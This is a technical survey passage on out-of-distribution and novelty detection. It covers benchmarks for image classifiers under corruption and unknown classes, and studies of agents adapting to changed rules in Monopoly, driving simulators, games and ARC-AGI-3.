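Yang and colleagues then averaged results over 13 networks. On OpenImage-O, a set from another source, a version of ASH reached an AUROC of 90.1%, compared with 84.6% for MSP. On ImageNet-OOD it scored 79.5% and MSP scored 79.8%, and no detector beat MSP by as much as one point. Among the pictures on which ASH and MSP disagreed most, they found that ASH tended to reject those containing text. This tendency would raise a detector's score whenever the unknown pictures happened to contain more text than the known ones.

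### Accept the foggy truck, reject the auto-rickshaw

A detector that reacts to the style of a picture may reject a truck because it is in fog. Earlier benchmarks rarely penalised this because they either left out shifted pictures of known classes or counted them as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) criticises counting them as OOD as contrary to the aim of generalising beyond the training data. It proposes a "full-spectrum" test in which the detector must accept known classes under covariate shift and reject new classes. This reverses the scoring used by Wang and colleagues, who gave detectors credit for separating ImageNet-C's pictures from clean ones.

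In the full-spectrum test of *OpenOOD v1.5*, the images of known classes include 45,000 ordinary images, 10,000 from ImageNet-C, and all of ImageNet-R and ImageNetV2. Near-OOD AUROC falls by more than 10 points for most detectors, including MSP, which drops from 76.0% to 60.8%. MOS, which arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, has the smallest fall, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

MSP's AUROC on the shifted pictures alone works out at about 47%, slightly worse than guessing. This follows from the overall AUROC, which is the average of the AUROCs for the shifted and unshifted known pictures, weighted by the share of each. Just over half of the known pictures are shifted. ImageNet-C supplies only about a tenth of the known pictures, so most of the fall probably comes from the paintings and sculptures in ImageNet-R.

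Yang and colleagues tested ImageNet-C separately. MSP distinguished its images from images of unknown objects with an AUROC of 55.5%, and none of the other eight detectors did better. The researchers also set each detector's threshold to reject 75% of the images of unknown objects, then counted how many correct answers it also rejected.

| Correctly labelled pictures rejected (%) | Clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
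|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0 | 53.6 | 41.9 |
| Largest logit | 17.8 | 65.6 | 58.7 |
| ViM | 22.2 | 85.3 | 68.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 57.8 | 92.3 | 83.1 |

ViM detects images of unknown classes by combining a network's features with its logits. A ResNet-50 labels about 39% of ImageNet-C correctly when it has to answer every time. If a detector rejected those correct answers at the same rate as maximum softmax probability (MSP), only about 18% of the images would receive a correct answer that was also accepted. Adding a detector to a robust classifier could therefore remove much of its robustness.

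Researchers disagree about whether a detector should reject a photo of a truck in fog that the classifier would call a bus. In the full-spectrum test, rejecting it is a mistake, because trucks are a known class. Supporters of "failure detection" would count the rejection as a success, because it prevents a wrong answer. The choice affects which detector looks best. On clean ImageNet pictures and ImageNet-OOD, the largest logit scores higher than MSP at detecting new classes (80.5% to 79.8%) but lower at detecting failures (84.1% to 86.9%).

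Yang and colleagues traced the difference to pictures of known classes that the classifier mislabels. The largest logit gave these pictures higher scores than MSP did, and was no better at giving unknown objects low scores. The higher scores help if the detector is supposed to accept all known classes, but in a car they would let more wrong labels through.

### Does corruption training help?

*OpenOOD v1.5* also tested ResNet-50s trained with augmentation methods designed to improve robustness. The table lists each method's AUROC with MSP and its published mCE. The clean accuracies suggest that both figures are for the same networks.

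| Training | mCE | Near-OOD AUROC, standard (%) | Near-OOD AUROC, full-spectrum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.7 | 76.0 | 60.8 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 69.3 | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 77.5 | 63.1 |
| DeepAugment | 60.4 | 76.7 | 63.5 |

DeepAugment lowers the mCE by 16 points but raises the standard AUROC by less than one. On a 200-class version of the test with a smaller network, DeepAugment lowers the AUROC from 83.3% to 81.4%. The full-spectrum gains are larger, as expected. Training on altered pictures makes a network more confident about corrupted images of known classes, such as trucks, which raises the full-spectrum score even if the network is no better at detecting new classes, such as auto-rickshaws.

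Augmentation can look more useful with a different detector, such as SHE, which compares a picture's features with a stored pattern for the predicted class. AugMix raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, the best result in the comparison. On far-OOD pictures, AugMix made no difference to SHE, and DeepAugment lowered its AUROC from 83.0% to 78.9%.

### Do better classifiers notice more?

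Ordinary accuracy seems to predict how well a model detects new classes better than mCE does. Vaze and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset, such as six of CIFAR-10's ten, and tested whether they could detect the others. Across five standard benchmarks and three training methods, accuracy on the known classes correlated at 0.95 with AUROC on the unknown ones.

They repeated the comparison on ImageNet with two sets of 1,000 new classes, one close in meaning to the known classes and one more distant. Across many network designs, the correlation was 0.88 for the close classes and 0.63 for the distant ones. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. With better training and the largest logit as the score, an ordinary classifier matched or beat specialised methods on four of six benchmarks.

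One proposed explanation for why better classifiers also tend to be better at detecting new classes is calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. With unlimited data, the usual training loss is lowest for a calibrated classifier, so better classifiers should also be better calibrated. Their low confidence would then be a more reliable sign of a likely error, and perhaps of a new class.

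Going from likely errors to new classes is an inference, because calibration concerns only images from classes the classifier was taught. It does not limit the classifier's confidence on an image from a new class, such as an auto-rickshaw. A classifier that labelled every known vehicle correctly could be fully confident on every image, including the auto-rickshaw, and still be perfectly calibrated. The measured correlation is therefore stronger evidence than the theory behind it.

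The correlation also has exceptions. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, two vision transformers were about five points more accurate than ResNet-50 on ImageNet but not clearly better at detection. The paper suggests this may be because researchers designed most detectors for ResNets. If so, the benefit of higher accuracy depends on having a detection score that suits the model.

In 2022, Dietterich and Guyer proposed another explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, which holds that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features rather than the presence of new ones. An auto-rickshaw would get a low score because it lacks many of the features the network uses to identify a car or a truck, and its distinctive canopy would not affect the score.

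This is compatible with the correlation that Vaze and colleagues found, because a better classifier has probably learned more features whose absence it can detect. But it implies weaknesses that a high AUROC may not reveal. The model could miss an auto-rickshaw parked beside a bus, because the bus has many familiar features, and it could flag a truck in fog as unfamiliar, because the fog hides the features that would identify it.

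The high rejection rates on ImageNet-C fit the second prediction, but they don't show that missing features are the cause. Yang and colleagues also ran detectors on five untrained ResNet-50s with random weights. The detectors performed at about chance on ImageNet-OOD, as expected, but they still tended to treat severely blurred pictures as unfamiliar and noisy ones as familiar. The networks had no learned features to lose, so some of the response to blur must come from the network's design or from the scores themselves.

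### Five kinds of picture, one threshold

Published studies usually test corruptions, attacks and new classes separately, often on different networks. Spratling (2023), in *A Comprehensive Assessment Benchmark for Rigorously Evaluating Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, tests each network on all three, as well as on clean pictures and unrecognisable ones, such as photographs with scrambled pixels. He uses a single maximum softmax probability (MSP) threshold throughout, set so that the network accepts 95% of the clean pictures it labels correctly.

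A network handles a known picture properly if it accepts the picture and labels it correctly, or rejects one it would have mislabelled. It handles an unknown or unrecognisable picture properly only if it rejects it. Suppose a network accepts 60 of 100 foggy pictures with the right label and 10 with the wrong one, and rejects the other 30, of which it would have mislabelled 20. Its score is 80%. Without the detector that rejects pictures, it would have labelled only 70% correctly.

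Spratling trained the same ResNet-18 design in different ways on CIFAR-10, which makes the experiments a good test of whether improving one kind of robustness also improves another. The first column below gives accuracy without rejection, and the others give the share of images the network handled correctly.

| Training | Accuracy on corruptions (%) | New classes (%) | Unrecognisable pictures (%) | Attacked pictures (%) |
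|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.6 | 74.6 | 62.6 | 3.6 |
| Added noise | 82.3 | 51.9 | 56.3 | 29.6 |
| Adversarial | 75.7 | 49.8 | 13.3 | 68.6 |
| RegMixup | 80.4 | 69.4 | 90.0 | 14.8 |
| PixMix | 88.3 | 88.0 | 99.7 | 5.6 |

RegMixup trains on blends of two pictures as well as ordinary ones, and PixMix mixes training pictures with fractals and other complex patterns. Training with noise made the network more accurate on corrupted pictures but much worse at rejecting new classes. PixMix improved both but left the network with almost no resistance to attacks. Better accuracy on corrupted pictures therefore did not reliably come with better rejection of new classes or better resistance to attacks.

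Noise training may impair the rejection of new classes only on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, it raised the rejection rate from 42.4% to 46.7%. PixMix performed best on corruptions and new classes in both datasets, so its advantage is less likely to be an artifact of one dataset.

Spratling's results also depend heavily on the threshold. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network rejected 74.6% of the new-class pictures when he set the threshold to accept 95% of the correctly labelled clean pictures, but only 39.0% when he set it to accept 99%. The ranking of training methods stayed similar.

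For ImageNet, Spratling used published networks from RobustBench, a leaderboard that ranks models by their robustness to attacks or corruptions. Every column shows the share of images handled correctly.

| Network | Trained to resist | Corruptions (%) | New classes (%) | Unrecognisable pictures (%) | Attacked pictures (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Corruptions | 74.8 | 37.8 | 58.9 | 15.8 |
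| DeiT Base | Corruptions | 74.7 | 46.5 | 99.6 | 32.1 |
| Swin-L | Attacks | 78.9 | 45.6 | 95.7 | 76.9 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Attacks | 79.3 | 46.7 | 99.0 | 76.1 |

All four networks accepted more than half of the new-class pictures. The ResNet-50 from *The Many Faces of Robustness* accepted 62%. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary ResNet-50, so the figures don't show whether that network's training helped or harmed. The new-class pictures also include ImageNet-O, whose filtering puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage. The attack-resistant networks did best on corruptions, but their training may not be the reason, because they have almost 200 million parameters each, compared with the ResNet-50's 26 million.

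Spratling suggests that much of the work on resisting attacks may have been wasted, because an attacker could use random images instead. His strongest example is a leading attack-resistant network for CIFAR-100, which accepted about 94% of the unrecognisable pictures. The objection is serious for a system that accepts images from anyone, but less so for a car's camera, which will rarely record scrambled pixels. Training against attacks also does not always produce this weakness, since the two attack-resistant ImageNet networks rejected at least 95% of such pictures.

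*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2015) had already found a similar weakness in MSP thresholds. They helped somewhat with unknown objects but did not solve the problem of "fooling images", which look meaningless to people but which networks label with confidence.

### What is unknown to a web-scale model?

A class can be missing from a classifier's labels even though the network saw it in earlier training. Vaze and colleagues found that a vision transformer detected ImageNet classes outside its 1,000 labels better than expected from its accuracy. Before learning the standard 1,000 classes, it had trained on a larger ImageNet collection that included the others.

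The problem is greater for models trained on web data, which may contain pictures of almost any common object. *OpenOOD v1.5* compared a supervised network with two others of the same basic design, zero-shot CLIP and a simple ImageNet classifier trained on DINOv2's features. CLIP did much better than the supervised network on far-OOD pictures, but the near-OOD results were mixed. DINOv2 did better than the supervised network on both groups, in the standard and full-spectrum tests.

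These results measure how well a model detects that an object is missing from a list of labels, not how it would respond to something it had never seen. CLIP may have learned what an auto-rickshaw looks like, which should help it distinguish one from a truck even when "auto-rickshaw" isn't among the labels. The object no longer counts as unknown once an engineer adds the word to the list.

In *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) improve the match between pictures and text descriptions. They report beating existing methods by 15.26% and 18.88% on two full-spectrum benchmarks. Here too, the gain could come partly from what the underlying model had already learned about the "unknown" classes and partly from the method.

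Researchers could separate these causes by training one model on a web collection with every picture of chosen classes removed, and another on an equally large set that includes those classes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for artistic renditions. Removing a class such as auto-rickshaws would be harder, because they also appear in the background of pictures with captions that don't mention them.

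## Agents in environments whose rules or contents change

A classifier shown an unfamiliar object, such as an auto-rickshaw, only has to reject the image, but a self-driving car must also decide whether to brake, and that decision affects what it sees next. *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), a call for proposals from DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, defines novelty as situations that violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. For a self-driving car, this includes unknown objects, icy roads, changes in other drivers' behaviour and a new destination.

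*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the eight levels of novelty in DARPA's SAIL-ON programme: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. The programme aimed to develop agents that could detect a change, work out what had changed and adapt to it. In its call for proposals, DARPA argued that methods for rejecting unknown image classes would not be enough, because they don't apply to changes in the environment, task or goals.

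DARPA also objected that researchers often invented the novelties that their own systems then had to handle. SAIL-ON therefore had some teams write software to generate novelties and others build agents without knowing what those novelties would be. A government team checked the results. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023. DARPA's *SAIL-ON* page now lists it as complete.

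### Monopoly with hidden changes

One of SAIL-ON's test domains was the board game Monopoly. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (Kejriwal and Thomas, 2025) describes the test. An agent plays a series of games against three programmed opponents. At some point the simulator changes the game, and the change lasts until the series ends. The agent's developers don't know in advance what the change will be or when it will come.

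The evaluation used about 45 to 50 novelties of three types. Kejriwal and Thomas published the examples below, which are not the hidden novelties.

| Type | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A feature of something already in the game | One property gets a new colour |
| Class | The kinds of object in the game | A new kind of building joins houses and hotels |
| Representation | The layout of the board | Each tax square grows to five squares |

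A change that looks small can matter a lot. In Monopoly, players normally have to own both Boardwalk and Park Place, the two most expensive properties, before they can build on either. If Boardwalk alone turns lime green, it forms its own colour group and its owner can build there at once. If both turn lime green, players can play as before. Adding a third die makes it impossible to move from Park Place to Boardwalk in one roll, because that takes a total of two. With two dice, the chance is 1 in 36.

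The agent sends a signal when it is confident that the game has changed. Some changes are obvious, but a loaded die may take many rolls to detect. Kejriwal and Thomas measure adaptation by the share of games the agent wins before and after the change. They also record its wins near the end of the series, when it has had time to adjust. They don't describe a score for how well the agent characterises the change.

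The organisers hide the novelties but periodically release some to help the teams improve. They also trust the teams not to exploit clues in the software.

### Winning without noticing

Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, describe an agent that did best on most measures in one independent evaluation. For each possible move, it estimates the value of the resulting position:

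V = assets + short-term rent + long-term rent + monopoly potential

The rent terms are the rent the agent expects to collect minus the rent it expects to pay, over five turns and over five trips around the board. For the last term, it estimates how much rent each colour group could bring in and halves the figure for every property it doesn't own in that group. It then uses the highest result.

The agent can adapt without retraining because these calculations use rents, group sizes and dice probabilities as variables. It puts any new rent it observes into the formula, and after each roll it updates its estimate of how often each die lands on each number. A new kind of object is presumably harder to handle, because the formula may have no variable for it.

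The evaluators ran trials of 100 games, introducing one change in each trial. They counted a detection only if the agent had raised no false alarm beforehand.

| Change | Detected by the agent (%) | Detected by best competitor (%) | Games won by the agent (%) | Games won by best competitor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76.5 | 63.6 |
| Class, easy | 40.0 | 20.0 | 71.1 | 58.4 |
| Class, medium | 46.7 | 20.0 | 64.9 | 61.9 |
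| Class, hard | 48.0 | 24.0 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Attribute, easy | 90.3 | 80.0 | 70.5 | 62.3 |
| Attribute, medium | 90.0 | 90.0 | 94.4 | 68.5 |
| Attribute, hard | 75.0 | 20.0 | 61.5 | 46.2 |
| Representation, easy | 52.0 | 3.3 | 75.0 | 58.4 |
| Representation, medium | 32.0 | 13.3 | 78.1 | 50.9 |
| Representation, hard | 32.0 | 20.0 | 81.6 | 67.7 |

The agent's ability to detect a change was quite separate from its ability to cope with it. It detected hard representation changes in only 32% of trials, yet won more games than in ordinary Monopoly. It detected hard class changes more often, but its win rate fell to 28.9%, little better than the 25% expected of four equal players. The detection rates are also imprecise, because they appear to come from about 25 to 31 trials each, which would give a rate near 50% a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

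The official measure of adaptation divides the agent's win rate after the change by a baseline agent's win rate before it. Like mCE, it gives a higher score to a system that was already strong. After medium class changes, the agent scored higher than its best competitor, although its win rate had fallen by 11.6 points and the competitor's by only 1.7. Kejriwal and Thomas describe a different measure, the percentage change in an agent's own win rate. It would reverse that order, because the agent's win rate fell by 15% and the competitor's by 3%. This assumes that the same competitor supplied both figures, which the results don't make clear.

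### Roundabouts, hills and unusual turns

CARNOVEL tests whether driving agents can handle kinds of road that they never saw in training. Filos, Tigas and colleagues built it in the driving simulator CARLA for their 2020 paper, *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* The agents learned by imitating an autopilot in one simulated town, then faced roundabouts, hills and turns that weren't right angles. A drive counted as a success only if the agent reached its destination without an accident or traffic violation.

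Filos and colleagues also proposed a driving method, robust imitative planning (RIP). It trains several models to estimate how likely an expert driver would be to take a given path. For a scene x and path y, the models' disagreement is

u(y) = Var over k of [ log q_k(y | x) ]

where q_k is the probability according to model k. High disagreement suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. One version of RIP chooses the path with the best average score across the models, and a more cautious version chooses the path whose lowest score is highest.

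Suppose three models give path A log-probabilities of −1, −1 and −6, and each gives path B −3. A has the better average, about −2.7 against −3. The cautious version picks B, because one model assigns a very low probability to an expert taking A.

The table shows the percentage of successful drives. DIM is a related method that uses a single model. LbC drives from camera images, while LbC-GT gets the true state of the scene directly from the simulator.

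| Agent | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LbC | 0 | 50.0 | 8.0 | 20.0 |
| LbC-GT | 2.9 | 5.0 | 0 | 65.5 |
| DIM | 74.3 | 70.0 | 20.0 | 47.1 |
| RIP, average | 84.3 | 97.5 | 38.0 | 64.5 |
| RIP, cautious | 87.1 | 87.5 | 42.0 | 62.7 |

LbC and DIM had scored close to 100% on the standard CARLA test, where agents train in one town and drive in another. In a table, Filos and colleagues report scores of 8% and 20% for them on roundabouts. This is a very large drop, though Filos and colleagues overstate it when they write that both score "almost 0%".

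LbC-GT had the highest success rate in the busy town but failed every roundabout. It had learned to drive on a particular kind of road. Training on foggy or noisy images could not have helped, because it didn't have to recognise anything in a camera image.

CARNOVEL measures detection as the correlation between an agent's uncertainty and its accidents and violations, and recovery as the percentage of successful manoeuvres in new scenes where methods that ignore uncertainty fail. Filos and colleagues report neither score. To assess detection, they collected 50 crashes for each method and looked at its uncertainty four seconds earlier. Disagreement among RIP's models was a useful warning, but DIM's likelihood estimate was not. The best available evidence on recovery is the success rates. On roundabouts, the cautious version of RIP succeeded about twice as often as DIM but still failed 58% of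 the time.

An adaptive version switches to the autopilot for a demonstration when the models disagree too much, then trains on that demonstration. Its success rate rose with the number of demonstrations. It can learn about a new road while driving, but only with an expert available to take over. It can also forget what it learned earlier.

The results for RIP need more caution than those for the older methods, because Filos and colleagues designed both RIP and the test. DARPA had objected to this kind of arrangement a year earlier.

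### Strategies that cannot adapt

*Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds* (Kejriwal, Thomas and Li, 2026) measures how much damage a change does when a player can't respond to it. Thirty programs with fixed strategies played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma under 20 altered sets of payoffs, and ten others played two-player poker under five rule changes.

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. The original payoffs were 6 each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 and the cooperator nothing. Mutual cooperation gives the pair more in total than mutual defection, so the game isn't zero-sum. Kejriwal and colleagues made the comparison zero-sum by scoring the players relative to each other, so that their scores add up to 1.

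The average scores of 27 strategies differed from their original scores at the 99% confidence level, and the average score of one more differed at the 95% level. The simplest strategies, always cooperating and always defecting, varied most, with scores from about 0.35 to 0.65. Tit-for-Tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent's previous move, varied very little.

Kejriwal and colleagues measured how disruptive each change was by the average absolute difference it made to the scores:

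Impact = average over all pairs of | score after − score before |

The seven changes listed as high-impact are exactly those in which a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector. This makes sense because the two players' payoffs differ only when one cooperates and the other defects. Reversing which player earns more in that case turns winners into losers, even though both strategies stay the same.

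A strategy that succeeds under a game's original rules may fail catastrophically after the rules change, according to one study. For example, under the original payoffs, no opponent can outscore a player who always defects, because the defector earns more or ties in every round. If the payoffs change so that a lone cooperator earns more than a lone defector, the same player can never outscore anyone. The study doesn't compare each strategy's original strength with its later loss, so it doesn't show that strong strategies generally suffer more.

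Tit-for-Tat also stays stable without adapting. It copies its opponent, so the two players defect almost equally often and their totals usually stay close whatever the payoffs are. The relative score also hides some large differences in earnings. Under one set of payoffs, both players got 20,000 when they chose differently and 60 when they chose alike, so every strategy scored 0.5 however much it earned.

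In poker, the player that chose its actions at random had the highest average score after the rule changes. Kejriwal and colleagues suggest that a rule change has little to disrupt when a player follows no pattern. But they measure robustness by the score after the change, not by how much the score fell. The random player was already strong against some opponents under the normal rules, where one of the more elaborate strategies ended up with only 24% of the money against it.

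### ARC-AGI-3 and its two September scores

General AI models have recently improved very quickly at figuring out unfamiliar environments. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with interactive environments that come without instructions, so a model has to try actions, observe their effects and work out how to succeed. People can solve all the environments.

When the ARC Prize Foundation released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%, according to the April revision of its paper, *ARC-AGI-3*. In July, the foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on its standard harness, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. No higher score on that harness appears to have followed by early October.

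A harness is the software that shows a model the test environment and passes on its actions. The foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on two harnesses on the same day, so the difference in scores doesn't show progress over time. The model scored 62.7% on the standard harness, and the foundation treats this as the figure to compare with other models. It scored 99.9% on a harness with context-management features designed by OpenAI, which control what information from earlier steps the model has available. That score reflects both the model and OpenAI's software. The gap suggests that many of the failures on the standard harness came from trouble keeping track of a long interaction, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

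Even the lower score is strong evidence that unfamiliar environments are not out of reach for agents. A conclusion drawn from the March results would have been out of date within six months.

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test how agents handle novelty that appears during deployment. Exploration is part of the task from the start of each environment, so a model doesn't need to detect a change or abandon an established strategy. By contrast, a Monopoly agent may have played dozens of ordinary games before the dice change without warning, and a self-driving car may meet its first roundabout at full speed. Failed experiments also do little harm in a test environment, but a car can't safely learn about ice by skidding.

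### Do corruption gains carry over?

No published study appears to have measured both ImageNet-C-style corruption robustness and adaptation to open-world novelty in the same systems. The closest evidence comes from agents tested on changes in both appearance and environment. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* compares such results from RL-ViGen, a benchmark for agents that act on camera images.

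In one experiment, seven agents learned to control a robot arm and earned similar training scores, between 406 and 461. The researchers then changed the background or swapped the arm for another model, which looked different and could move differently in response to the same command.

| Agents | Score with a new background | Score with a new arm |
|---|---|---|
| SGQN, PIE-G, SRM and SVEA | 242 to 305 | 98 to 103 |
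| DrQ-v2, CURL and DrQ | 48 to 59 | 76 to 91 |

The first four agents had an average advantage of about 217 points with a new background but only about 18 with a new arm, so their visual robustness helped little, if at all, when the arm changed.

RL-ViGen's driving results show the same pattern. SVEA scored about 90 in training and 98 in mildly altered weather and lighting, but 3.3 on new road layouts. SRM fell from 90 in the same altered conditions to 13 on the new roads. Across all seven agents, the rank correlation between average percentage loss in altered weather and loss on new roads is about 0.54, a moderate positive relation that could easily be chance with so few agents. The training scores used to calculate these losses are also approximate, because they were read off published graphs.

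DrQ lost the smallest share of its score on the new roads, 58%, but it had scored only 38 in training. A small loss can make a weak system look better than it is, as it does in relative mCE. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) warn of the same problem in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, which tests models that predict where road users will go. When they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users and removed those users, a basic model's error at the end of the predicted path rose by 12%, from 11.4 to 12.8 metres. A much better model's error rose by 21%, but only from 2.4 to 2.9 metres. Navarro and colleagues therefore score prediction quality separately from stability.

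Robust Gymnasium, another benchmark in the taxonomy paper, includes something closer to a corruption test. A simulated running robot trained without noise, then was tested with noise added to either its observations or its actions. At the lower noise level, noisy observations reduced its score by 84% and noisy actions reduced it by 34%. These figures cover a single training method, so they can't show whether making an agent more robust to noisy observations would also make it more robust to noisy actions.

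Another reason to expect poor transfer is that the tasks differ. Corruption training teaches a classifier to give the same answer when an image changes, whereas an agent may need to act differently after a rule change even if the image stays the same. For example, if a third die is added to Monopoly, a player who can read the board perfectly still has to work out how the die affects the value of Boardwalk. Good vision is still useful, because a self-driving car approaching a roundabout in fog must detect the road before it can plan how to drive on it.

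Gains on ImageNet-C transfer unevenly even to other image-classification benchmarks. Most augmentation methods kept only part of their gain on the dissimilar corruptions of ImageNet-C-bar, and they added almost nothing on ImageNetV2 beyond what standard ImageNet accuracy predicted. It would be surprising if the same gains carried over better to environments with new rules. Poor transfer to these environments is therefore plausible, though nobody has measured how weak it is, and there is no good reason to treat a low mCE as evidence that an agent can adapt.

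A direct test would be to train two copies of the same driving agent, only one of them on augmented images such as those AugMix produces. Researchers could then compare the copies on familiar roads in fog, on roundabouts in clear weather, and on a road whose grip changes halfway through the drive.
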